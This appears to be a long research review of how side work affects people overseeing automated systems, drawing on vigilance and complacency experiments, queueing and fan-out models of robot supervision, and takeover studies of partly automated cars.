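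Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, found that people can also look too often. Their participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each reading and for inaccurate predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between readings even when these were best. Busy overseers may not be as cautious, because a pile of unanswered email may discourage checking more than an experimenter's penalty does.

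In Wickens's SEEV model, four factors influence where people look: salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes and head must move), expectancy (how often there is something new to see) and value (the cost of missing it). Wickens based expectancy on Senders's bandwidth. For the attendant, the first three factors favour the emails, which arrive every few minutes, with a chime, on the screen straight ahead, while the robots are across the room and look the same all morning. Value favours the robots, but less strongly if the attendant's supervisor counts emails.

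### Looking in time

Suppose a hazard becomes visible 6 seconds before a collision and the response takes 2 seconds, so the overseer must see the hazard within 4 seconds. If the overseer looks every T seconds and the hazard is equally likely to begin at any moment between looks, the overseer catches 4/T of hazards in time, or all of them if T is 4 or less. Looking every 10 seconds catches 40%, and looking every 5 seconds catches 80%.

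This calculation treats each look as instantaneous and assumes that the overseer looks at regular intervals. If looks come at random, the share is 1 − e^(−4/T), where T is now the average interval. Side work that absorbs the overseer can lower the share further. If the overseer needs 2 seconds to work out what is happening on the road, they must look up within the first 2 of the 4 seconds.

| Seconds between looks | Regular looks | Random looks | Regular looks, 2 seconds to reorient |
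|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 18% | 10% |

Looking at random intervals catches fewer hazards than looking at regular ones, because most hazards begin during the long gaps. An overseer who alternates between gaps of 1 second and 9 seconds looks every 5 seconds on average but catches only 50% of hazards. An average glance rate can therefore make an overseer who sometimes reads a long email seem safer than they are.

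A dedicated overseer who watched the road constantly would catch all of these hazards, but only about 70% of them if their mind wandered 30% of the time, in long spells during which they noticed nothing. A loaded overseer who looked up attentively every 5 seconds would catch more. This comparison favors the loaded overseer because it assumes that each look is attentive, when their mind may still be on the email.

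When overseers have more time to respond, side work need not make them miss any hazards. If they had ten minutes to deal with a hazard and the response took two, looking every five minutes would catch every hazard in time.

### How long an alarm waits

An overseer with reliable alarms doesn't have to keep looking, but may be busy when an alarm sounds. Queueing theory gives the average wait. Suppose one person handles alarms, review requests and side work in the order they arrive, and jobs take S minutes on average. Let ρ be the person's utilisation, the share of time spent working, and W the average wait before a job starts.

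Jobs arrive at a rate of ρ/S a minute and each stays for W + S minutes, so on average ρ(W + S)/S jobs are present. A new job has to wait for all of them, at S minutes each. That gives W = ρ(W + S), or

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With 3-minute jobs, the average wait is 3 minutes at 50% utilisation, 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. Only three more jobs an hour (19 instead of 16) raise utilisation from 80% to 95%.

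The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the person can keep up in the long run. It also assumes that job lengths vary widely, so that a job already under way will take another S minutes on average. Real work departs from these assumptions in ways that can make waits longer or shorter. One fault may set off a burst of alarms, which makes the waits longer. But an agent that has stopped for permission cannot make another request, so a developer with five such agents never has more than five requests waiting.

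When an alarm must be answered within a set time, the chance of waiting too long matters more than the average wait. Under the same assumptions, the chance of waiting more than t minutes is ρe^(−(1−ρ)t/S). If someone must start on an alarm within ten minutes, 9% of alarms wait too long at 50% utilisation, 41% at 80% and 80% at 95%.

Keeping staff fully busy therefore conflicts with responding quickly. At 50% utilisation the overseer is idle half the time, and filling most of that time with side work raises output but makes alarms wait much longer. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. In the 3-minute example, the average wait at 70% utilisation is 7 minutes.

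The conflict is much weaker if the overseer can put the side work down. In each of the following cases, alarms take up 20% of the overseer's time and side work 75%, for a total utilisation of 95%. If the overseer drops the side work whenever an alarm sounds, alarms wait only for other alarms, for an average of 45 seconds. If the overseer finishes the current 3-minute job first, the average wait is about three and a half minutes. If the jobs last half an hour on average and the overseer still finishes the current one first, the average wait is 29 minutes. An employer should therefore ask how quickly the overseer can leave the side work, as well as how much of it there is. Dropping work at once also has a drawback, since the overseer has to switch back to it later.

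A reviewer can also shorten the queue by rushing. Someone who gets 19 requests an hour and spends 3 minutes on each keeps people waiting 57 minutes. If the reviewer spends only 1 minute on each, the wait drops to less than 30 seconds. The people waiting will be pleased, but nobody can tell from the queue whether the reviews have become worse.

### How many machines one person can tend

An employer can also fill idle time by giving the overseer more machines. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that using an operator's free time productively was desirable, and that the trend was to use it for managing several robots.

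Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive a limit on the number of robots, which they call fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot therefore takes up IT minutes in every NT + IT, a share of IT/(NT + IT). Dividing the operator's whole time by that share gives

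fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

A robot that works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help takes 10% of the operator's time, so one person can tend ten robots, or tend one and spend 90% of the time on something else. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring this free time by giving operators a second task, such as mental arithmetic or reading email, and seeing how much of it they complete.

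Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula by having people race to search mazes with simulated robots. On average, participants kept about five of the most capable robots active at once, but only 1.5 of the simplest. All the robots had the same controls, so the formula should have implied the same interaction time for each type, and it roughly did. But when one type of robot moved more slowly, participants could run more of them, and the implied interaction time was about 40% higher at the slowest speed than at the fastest. Olsen and Wood attributed this increase to the work of checking on more robots and switching between them.

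The basic formula also leaves no room for waiting. It works only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. If ten robots with the times above need help at random moments, each waits about 2 minutes on average. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a 2-minute wait, the formula's answer drops from ten robots to four. That is too low, because the wait depends on the number of robots. With only four, each would wait about 20 seconds, and the formula would then give seven. The number of robots and the wait are consistent at about six robots.

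Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, in two half-hour sessions. A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough.

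Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not working on any other task at the time, so the long waits were not simply due to operators being busy with other tasks. But unnoticed problems caused more delay in the sessions with more replanning. In one version, the software recommended ways to avoid busy periods later in the mission, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule, which was a useful part of the same job, that they lost track of the drones.

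Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reviewed the literature and built a model in which each additional vehicle adds less to a mission's productivity than the one before, until adding another lowers productivity.

### What the models leave out

In the queue formula, the overseer with the least to do always responds fastest. The formula leaves out the vigilance decrement. It also leaves out boredom, which Cummings and Mitchell note can reduce an operator's awareness when the workload is low. Cutting utilisation from 50% to 10% would shorten the queue but might also make the overseer slower to notice an alarm.

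Fatigue changes the average time a job takes, which the formula treats as constant. Near full utilisation, a small change in that time has a large effect on the wait. If a tired reviewer with 19 requests an hour takes 3.1 minutes over each instead of 3, the average wait eventually rises from 57 minutes to 166. The queue would take longer than a normal shift to reach that length, but its growth during the shift would give the reviewer a strong reason to start skimming.

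Trust affects how often people look. The best interval in the model above depends on the failure rate, which real overseers have to guess. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed experiments in which people classified ships with the help of an automated adviser whose accuracy changed without warning. People's estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction but lagged behind the changes, and were strongly influenced by its most recent performance. An overseer who learns this way may look too rarely after a long run of successes, even if an update has just made the system worse. Distrust can have the opposite effect. Olsen and Wood found that people who did not trust a robot to solve small problems gave it shorter tasks, so they had to return to it sooner than its abilities required.

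Failures that raise no alarm never join the queue. The overseer has to find them by looking and then recall how the system works before acting, so the total delay is the wait from the glance example plus the reorientation time. Fan-out can also miss such failures. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active as long as it was moving, and their simulated robots could not crash. A real robot moving steadily towards the wrong place would count as active, so its overseer would appear to be coping well.

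## Laboratory experiments on monitoring during a second task

In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the system fails and who gets a second task, so they can measure in a few hours how many more failures overseers miss when they have other work. In the best-known experiments, from the early 1990s, people monitored an automated system well when they had nothing else to do and often badly when they had other tasks. Later experiments have found that people with nothing else to do also lose focus, and in a few of them a small second task helped.

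### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 participants on a simple flight simulator. Participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft's gauges for faults. They also had to catch any fault the system missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first of these experiments, in which 24 adults used a joystick to keep the target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The same screen showed four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a fault moved a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. When the automation detected a fault, a red light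 came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For some participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Each person completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last two.

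The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, participants whose automation varied caught significantly more of its misses. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never matched the other group.

In the 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also tested people whose only task was watching the gauges. These people caught the automation's misses very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable.

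The extra tasks alone do not explain the misses. During practice, participants did all three jobs by hand and both groups caught a high share of the faults. They began to miss faults when they had other work and a machine that usually monitored for them. The variable group caught more faults than the constant group without neglecting its other work, since its tracking and fuel management were no worse. Both groups had the same average number of faults to catch, four and a half in every ten minutes, so the constant group had just as much reason to check. Its failure to do so fits the definition of complacency.

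Good and poor monitoring may have differed by only a few seconds in the time between looks at the gauges. If finding and pressing the right key takes two seconds, an overseer has eight seconds to notice a fault. An overseer who looked every 10 seconds would then catch 80% of faults, and one who looked every 20 seconds would catch 40%.

The experiment's instructions may have exaggerated the effect of side work on monitoring. After practice, the experimenters told participants that the gauges were now automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks, although they still had to catch whatever the automation missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. This may explain some of the gap between these participants and those who had only the gauges, but it cannot explain why the constant group did worse than the variable group, because both received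 the same instructions. Employers give similar instructions when they tell an attendant that emails come first and that the robots mostly run without help.

### Reliable machines and experienced operators

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people neglect a very reliable system more than a mediocre one. In the 1992 experiment, participants whose automation always caught 14 faults did about as well as those whose automation always caught 9. This surprised the researchers, but the groups were small enough to hide a real difference. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer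 than when they did the task by hand.

If overseers catch a smaller share of the remaining faults as automation becomes more reliable, some of the benefit of better automation is lost. For example, if the automation catches 9 of 16 faults and the overseer catches 80% of the rest, together they catch about 91%. If better automation catches 14 of 16 but the overseer catches only 30% of the rest (an invented figure), the total is still about 91%. The overseer is also in a much worse position to take over if the better automation fails completely.

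Even the better automation in these experiments missed one fault in eight, a rate no airline would accept. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and the researchers also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. People monitored worse when the displays were harder to interpret and as they gained experience with the system. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that seems to report the same two studies, people who said they trusted and used automation more were poorer monitors.

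Practice can help overseers handle two jobs at once. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people did all three flight tasks by hand, and then the computer took over the tracking for ten minutes. At first they monitored the gauges more accurately when the computer did the tracking, but this advantage faded over four rounds as they got better at doing all three tasks together. However, as overseers practice, they also see the machine succeed repeatedly, and Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that this makes them check it less.

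A gradual decline can also be harder to notice after a long run of success. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026), people whose automated adviser started at 90% reliability reported a failure only after a larger drop than people whose adviser started out less reliable.

Professional training does not seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They explain it mainly by how people divide their attention, since operators with both manual and automated tasks tend to favour the manual ones. It can therefore occur in operators who are neither lazy nor careless.

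Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. But complacency persisted when two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen. Merritt and colleagues conclude that the problem is where people direct their attention, which is not always where they are looking. Putting the robots' camera feed beside the attendant's inbox would therefore probably help only a little.

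Attitudes may also affect how often people check automation. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people in an online survey how often they would check various automated systems while busy. People's general views on monitoring predicted their answers moderately well (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), but their views on using automation to lighten a workload did not. Asking about views on monitoring might help an employer choose overseers, although people may check less often on the job than they say they would.

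### Side work that fills the memory or uses another sense

A developer who is halfway through writing a function still has it in mind while checking on an agent. Psychologists imitate this by giving people something to remember during a vigilance task. Caggiano and Parasuraman found that detection declined over the course of the task when people had to remember visual positions, but not when they had to remember verbal material. If this applies to overseers, employers could give someone monitoring a visual display some verbal work without causing the same decline.

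In later, less encouraging experiments by William Helton and Paul Russell, both kinds of memory load made performance decline faster, whether people were watching for letters or for positions in space. Remembering positions did extra harm when people were also watching for positions. Choosing side work of a different kind from the monitoring task therefore seems to reduce the interference without removing it.

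Having the second task use a different sense has a similar, partial benefit. Mark St. John and Michael Risser gave people spoken digits to rearrange in their heads while they watched a screen for targets. The participants could keep their eyes on the screen, but they still detected fewer targets when the digits arrived while a target was in view. The attendant who watches robots could therefore miss a jam while on a phone call, even when looking at the robots.

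### What happens to people with nothing else to do

Researchers disagree about why dedicated overseers get worse over time. Some think the task is so monotonous that people disengage, so a second task might re-engage them. Others think watching uses up mental resources, so a second task should make the decline worse. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the monotony explanation with questionnaires on workload and stress, and concluded that watching is hard work. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone.

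People's thoughts drift while they monitor automation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 people to supervise an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. Participants had to click to acknowledge each manoeuvre and intervene if the autopilot chose a path that led to a collision. About every two minutes, a question on another screen asked what they had been thinking about. The share of answers describing thoughts unrelated to the task, such as a memory or their last meal, rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten minutes of a 50-minute session. Another 33% of answers in those last ten minutes described thoughts about the task in general, such as how well they were doing, so participants were focused on the autopilot only about a fifth of the time.

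The autopilot's reliability made no clear difference to how much participants' minds wandered, whether it made 5 mistakes in 67 manoeuvres or 27, even though they trusted the error-prone version less. Busy people might check an unreliable machine more often, but unreliability does not seem to stop idle people's minds from wandering, so complacency and mind wandering may need different remedies.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had participants supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. Their ability to sustain attention declined during the session, but their reaction times generally became shorter.

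The best performer spent most of the session giving the vehicles either full attention or part of it. The next best scored only 1% lower, though he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He switched back to the vehicles periodically, which gave the automation just enough help. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently.

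This is the best evidence that an overseer can do something else and still do the job well, but it does not show that the distraction helped. "More than a third" may be less than the average participant's "almost half", and people who are good at the task may be able to tolerate more distraction. The participants also chose when to turn away, and an employer who gives overseers a quota of emails takes away some of that choice.

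### Disengaged or tired?

An overseer who responds slowly may have stopped thinking about the task or be getting tired, and giving them something to do is an obvious remedy only for the first problem. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to try to tell these states apart. Twelve participants monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever the altitude, speed, heading or flap position changed significantly, they had to judge whether the change went in the same direction as the last one. The waits between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers treated long waits as a cause of disengagement and time on the task as a cause of reduced vigilance.

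People responded more slowly after longer waits. Based on the fitted trend, responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. Before these slower responses, people moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for longer. But as the session went on, they looked at each spot more briefly, and blinked more often and for longer. The blink rate rose by nearly two thirds from the first block of the session to the last. Yet their responses did not become slower or less accurate over the 90 minutes, perhaps because they had a break halfway through.

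The results suggest that regular involvement keeps people ready to respond, but the involvement in this experiment came from the monitoring task itself. Asking an overseer to judge the autopilot's decisions more often may help in a way that unrelated work, such as an expense report, would not. Ficarella and colleagues also left out trials with no response, about one in ten, although those failures would worry an employer most.

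### Side tasks as a remedy

St. John and Risser's first experiment, from 2007, directly tested whether extra work could restore attention. French, Carretta and Flach (2011) describe it in *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*. Participants spent 45 minutes looking for a truck symbol that was slightly larger than the others. Three targets appeared each minute, each for less than half a second. Participants did this once without interruptions and once with an interruption whenever they missed a target. For some, the interruption was a ringtone, while others heard three or four digits and had to rearrange them mentally.

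All the interruptions reduced misses by about 30%. A miss rate of 40%, for example, would fall to 28%. Participants whose attention had declined most without interruptions benefited most. But the digits worked no better than the ringtone, so the benefit seems to have come from being interrupted rather than from doing extra work. Another possible explanation is that participants learned that an interruption meant they had just missed something, because one followed every miss. Feedback on performance also reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but an employer cannot give feedback on a failure that nobody noticed.

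St. John and Risser's later experiment avoided this problem by detecting inattention from measurements of the eyes, head and brain activity. Eighteen people kept a 40-minute watch, and a demanding second task appeared either when the equipment detected inattention or at random times. The people whose second task followed their own lapses had 17% fewer misses. Both groups still got worse over the session, and the comparison does not show whether either did better than people with no second task would have.

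Two attempts to extend these findings failed. In a more realistic task, French and colleagues had 16 military and civilian employees of a US Air Force base watch simulated video of two city intersections for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour. A target appeared about every two and a half minutes and stayed visible for around 11 seconds. Neither ringtones nor digit tasks, which now came on a partly random schedule, significantly changed how many targets people caught or how many false alarms they raised. Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, included a condition with no side task and again found no evidence that the digit task helped.

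French and colleagues suspect that the timing explains the result and that a side task may have to respond to signs of inattention. Their experiment had about 18 targets in a session and 16 participants divided between two kinds of interruption, so it was too small to settle this and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Good timing also requires equipment that can recognise inattention. Ficarella and colleagues used eye movements to predict whether a person's next response would be fast or slow, and were right at most 56% of the time, against 50% by guessing. A side task triggered by that signal would often interrupt an attentive overseer.

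Short mental breaks have also had mixed results. A telephone call helped Mackworth's watchers, but Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, cast doubt on such remedies. Mishler and Chen, however, found in *Boring but Demanding* that a task unrelated to driving reduced the vigilance decrement in a simulated, partly automated car.

### Which side work is less harmful

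No experiment described here varied the features of side work one at a time, so any advice about them is partly guesswork. The most important feature is probably whether the overseer can leave the work alone. In the flight simulator, the tracking target drifted as soon as the participant stopped correcting it, so every look at the gauges immediately and visibly worsened the tracking. An email does not get worse while the attendant looks at the robots, but a phone call with a customer may, which could cancel out the advantage of leaving the attendant's eyes free.

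The work should also leave little to remember. Sorting receipts is better in this respect than writing a function, because someone can forget each receipt after putting it down. Remembering even three or four digits for a few seconds caused people to miss targets in front of them.

A second task that keeps the overseer's eyes on the system is better than one that takes them away, but the experiments with centrally placed displays show that looking at the system is not enough to ensure good oversight.

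Overseers probably also do better if they can choose when to work and when to look, as Cummings and colleagues' participants did. But those participants' vehicles needed input only every 10 to 30 minutes, whereas the flight simulator's faults lasted ten seconds. An overseer who checked the gauges only when convenient would have missed most of them. Being able to choose helps only if overseers judge correctly how often to look, and the constant group in the complacency experiments misjudged this.

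These features make side work safer but tend to make it less profitable. Employers want overseers to finish things, which usually means long tasks that have deadlines and require concentration. The side tasks that St. John and Risser found helpful were short and produced nothing of value. An employer who only wants to keep an overseer alert could use a ringtone, although participants found it more frustrating than the digits.

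### What laboratories leave out

Failures are far more common in the laboratory than at work. In the complacency experiments, even the more reliable automation missed 12 faults an hour, which is 12,000 times the failure rate of a system that fails once in 1,000 hours. Overseers with no other task did very well over half an hour of frequent faults, but they might do much worse in a job where nothing happens for months. Overseers with a second task would probably do worse too, and these experiments don't show whether the gap between the two groups would grow or shrink.

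Sessions are also short. Most of those described here lasted between 30 and 90 minutes. Cummings and colleagues' lasted four hours, but drone operators' shifts can last 12, according to MIT News. An experiment that ends the same day cannot show whether overseers lose their skills over several years, or whether they eventually develop a good routine for combining two jobs.

Participants often receive more information than real overseers do. Strickland and colleagues re-analysed ship-classification experiments in which 260 undergraduates learned after every decision whether the automated adviser had been right. An overseer at work may never find out about a missed error. The researchers excluded 20 students who did not seem to be taking part seriously, which is reasonable in a study of learning, but disengaged overseers in a workplace stay on duty.

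Participants also have little at stake. They don't lose a bonus if they neglect the fuel tanks, and they aren't in danger if they miss a faulty engine. Real overseers might be more careful than volunteers because they fear an accident, or less careful because a manager counts the work they finish. Telling participants to focus on the manual tasks only mildly imitates the pressure from such a manager.

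The laboratory tasks are also simpler than many real jobs. Wohleber (2019) points out that someone operating several drones, unlike a participant in the usual vigilance experiment, has to switch between different tasks with help from automation. Wohleber therefore used a multi-drone simulation with 131 participants to test whether theories of vigilance apply to such work.

Researchers could make the failures more realistic by giving each participant only one, as Bailey and Scerbo did in part of their work. To observe the 40 or so failures needed under each arrangement, they would need about 80 people, each watching for hours before anything went wrong. That would be expensive, but much quicker than collecting the same data on the job.

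## Driving studies: what people do when the car drives itself

Drivers of partly automated cars supervise a machine for weeks or years, on real roads, at some risk to themselves. Researchers have filmed these drivers and have also tested thousands of people in driving simulators, where the automation can fail suddenly without anyone getting hurt. These studies are closer to real jobs than studies of people watching dials and gauges, although most of the drivers chose their own distractions rather than being given other work.

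### Two bargains about side work

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car never needs a driver). Levels 2 and 3 matter most for side work. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when needed, without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or play a game. When the car is reaching the limits of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, and the driver must take over.

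A Level 2 driver who answers a message is therefore neglecting the job, while a Level 3 driver who does the same is using the car as its maker intended. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, describe the move from Level 2 to Level 3 as a change from doing two tasks at once to switching between them. A distracted Level 2 driver is like an overseer who glances up every few seconds and may glance too late. A Level 3 driver is more like someone waiting for an alarm, who must then leave the other task quickly and well.

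Level 3 automation allows the driver to look away from the road, which works only if the car detects its own limits in time. If it fails to detect a stationary lorry, it won't prompt the driver to take over, and the driver may not be watching the road.

### How long a takeover takes

In a typical experiment, participants sit in a simulator while the car drives itself along a motorway. Some play a game on a tablet and others do nothing. Then an alarm sounds because two crashed cars are blocking the lane ahead. Researchers measure the takeover time, which is the time from the alarm (or from the first sign of danger, if there is no alarm) to the participant's response. Many studies count a response as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

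The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20, and the longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for a minute before it handed over control.

To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same experiments:

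| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Getting a takeover request, rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

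At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 42 metres in 1.33 seconds and 9 metres in 0.29 seconds. The 1.33-second delay for handheld devices may be too high. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, to allow for other differences between the experiments, holding a device added only about half a second to a typical takeover of 2.15 seconds, and a visual task added 0.2 seconds. Both methods suggest that holding a device delays a takeover more than a visual task does.

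Mentally demanding tasks, such as remembering a sequence of items, had no significant effect on takeover time. This is surprising if the bottleneck theory is right that people can choose only one response at a time. But a driver can abandon a memory task as soon as the alarm sounds, whereas a driver holding a tablet has to put it down first. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive the alarm and work out what it meant. A bottleneck might still add a few tenths of a second that the averages are too rough to show.

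Later syntheses mostly agree. Shi and Bengler looked only at Level 3 and expressed the differences in standard deviations, so if takeover times in an experiment typically vary by one second around their average, an effect of 0.5 is half a second. Doing an active task instead of monitoring the car had an effect of 0.66, averaged over 12 studies. Having to put something away had an effect of 0.63, and doing a visual rather than a non-visual task had an effect of 0.33. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), which covers 42 papers, likewise found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands together caused longer delays than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind.

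The syntheses disagree about whether side work should resemble driving. Weaver and DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020) combined 51 Level 3 experiments and found that side tasks harmed takeovers most when they made the same demands on the driver as driving does. Shi and Bengler, by contrast, found that people took over more slowly after tasks that used different mental processes from driving. Both findings can be right, because a driver listening to a podcast can still watch the traffic but may need a moment to switch from listening to steering. Shi and Bengler's effect was tiny, at 0.1 standard deviations, so an employer choosing side work should probably give more weight to leaving the eyes and hands free.

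*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that researchers have reached no consensus on how side tasks affect takeover time. It notes that drivers generally take longer to take over when the side task is more complex, but that someone who knows a complex task well, such as counting change, may find it easy. An experienced clerk might therefore be a safer overseer than a new one doing the same paperwork.

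### Why a slow takeover may be a good one

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with three seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, while those with seven seconds took 3.04. The second group was slower because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before touching the controls. A takeover time therefore reflects how quickly drivers think they need to act as well as how quickly they can, so comparing overseers who have other work with those who don't is fair only if both groups have the same amount of time.

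In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues mention, drivers who had a high mental workload and little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who looks first. This matters especially for mentally demanding side tasks, which may make the manoeuvre worse without delaying it. Weaver and DeLucia included measures of quality as well as timing, and concluded that side tasks made takeovers worse.

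According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who are more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. But in complex situations they don't always complete the takeover sooner, and two experiments found that they don't necessarily steer or brake any better. One of those experiments also found that mental stress made takeovers worse, and a third identified mental load as a critical predictor of safety. An overseer who knows where every other car is may therefore still handle the takeover poorly if their mental load is high.

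Drivers are less aware of the road when they do other things while the car drives itself, and phones seem to be especially bad for awareness. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*, 20 people took over a simulated car after doing other things. They were ready to drive after 4.5 seconds, and their awareness of the scene was lowest when they had been using their phones.

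Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews, one of which found that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and the other that 10 seconds is adequate. Both figures are several times the average takeover time, which leaves room for slow responders and for looking before acting. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their own averages to set a safe limit.

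### What the takeover averages leave out

A driver who never responds has no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages left such drivers out. The averages are therefore little help in estimating the catch rate. If a side task made one driver in ten miss the alarm and delayed the other nine by 0.1 seconds, it would look almost harmless, because the average would reflect only the short delay.

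Crashes come from the slowest responses. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation in those times (a correlation of 0.82), so a task that raises the average probably also produces more very slow responses. However, the average doesn't show how often drivers fall asleep.

Nearly all the experiments also gave the driver an alarm. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request. The research is therefore mostly about the Level 3 arrangement, in which the car tells the driver when to take over, even where the simulated car was Level 2. It provides little evidence about failures that a Level 2 driver has to notice without an alarm, which are where the looking-away model predicts the most harm from side work.

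Participants were also expecting trouble, whereas someone whose car has driven perfectly for six months is less likely to expect it. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and participants were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. On the other hand, simulators may make people slower because nothing terrible happens if they crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. That is less than half the average from the experiments, though the manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

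### Whether an engaging task keeps a driver alert

A dedicated overseer who only watches the car drive loses attention quickly. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 young adults drive a simulator by hand and with Level 2 automation, in stretches of five to six minutes. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button when they heard a rarer, high-pitched one. Scalp electrodes measured how strongly their brains responded. The response was weaker with the automation on, which the researchers take as a sign that people were giving less attention to the whole situation. It also weakened as the session went on. Boredom from a long drive cannot explain a drop within six minutes, so having too little to do seems to reduce attention almost at once.

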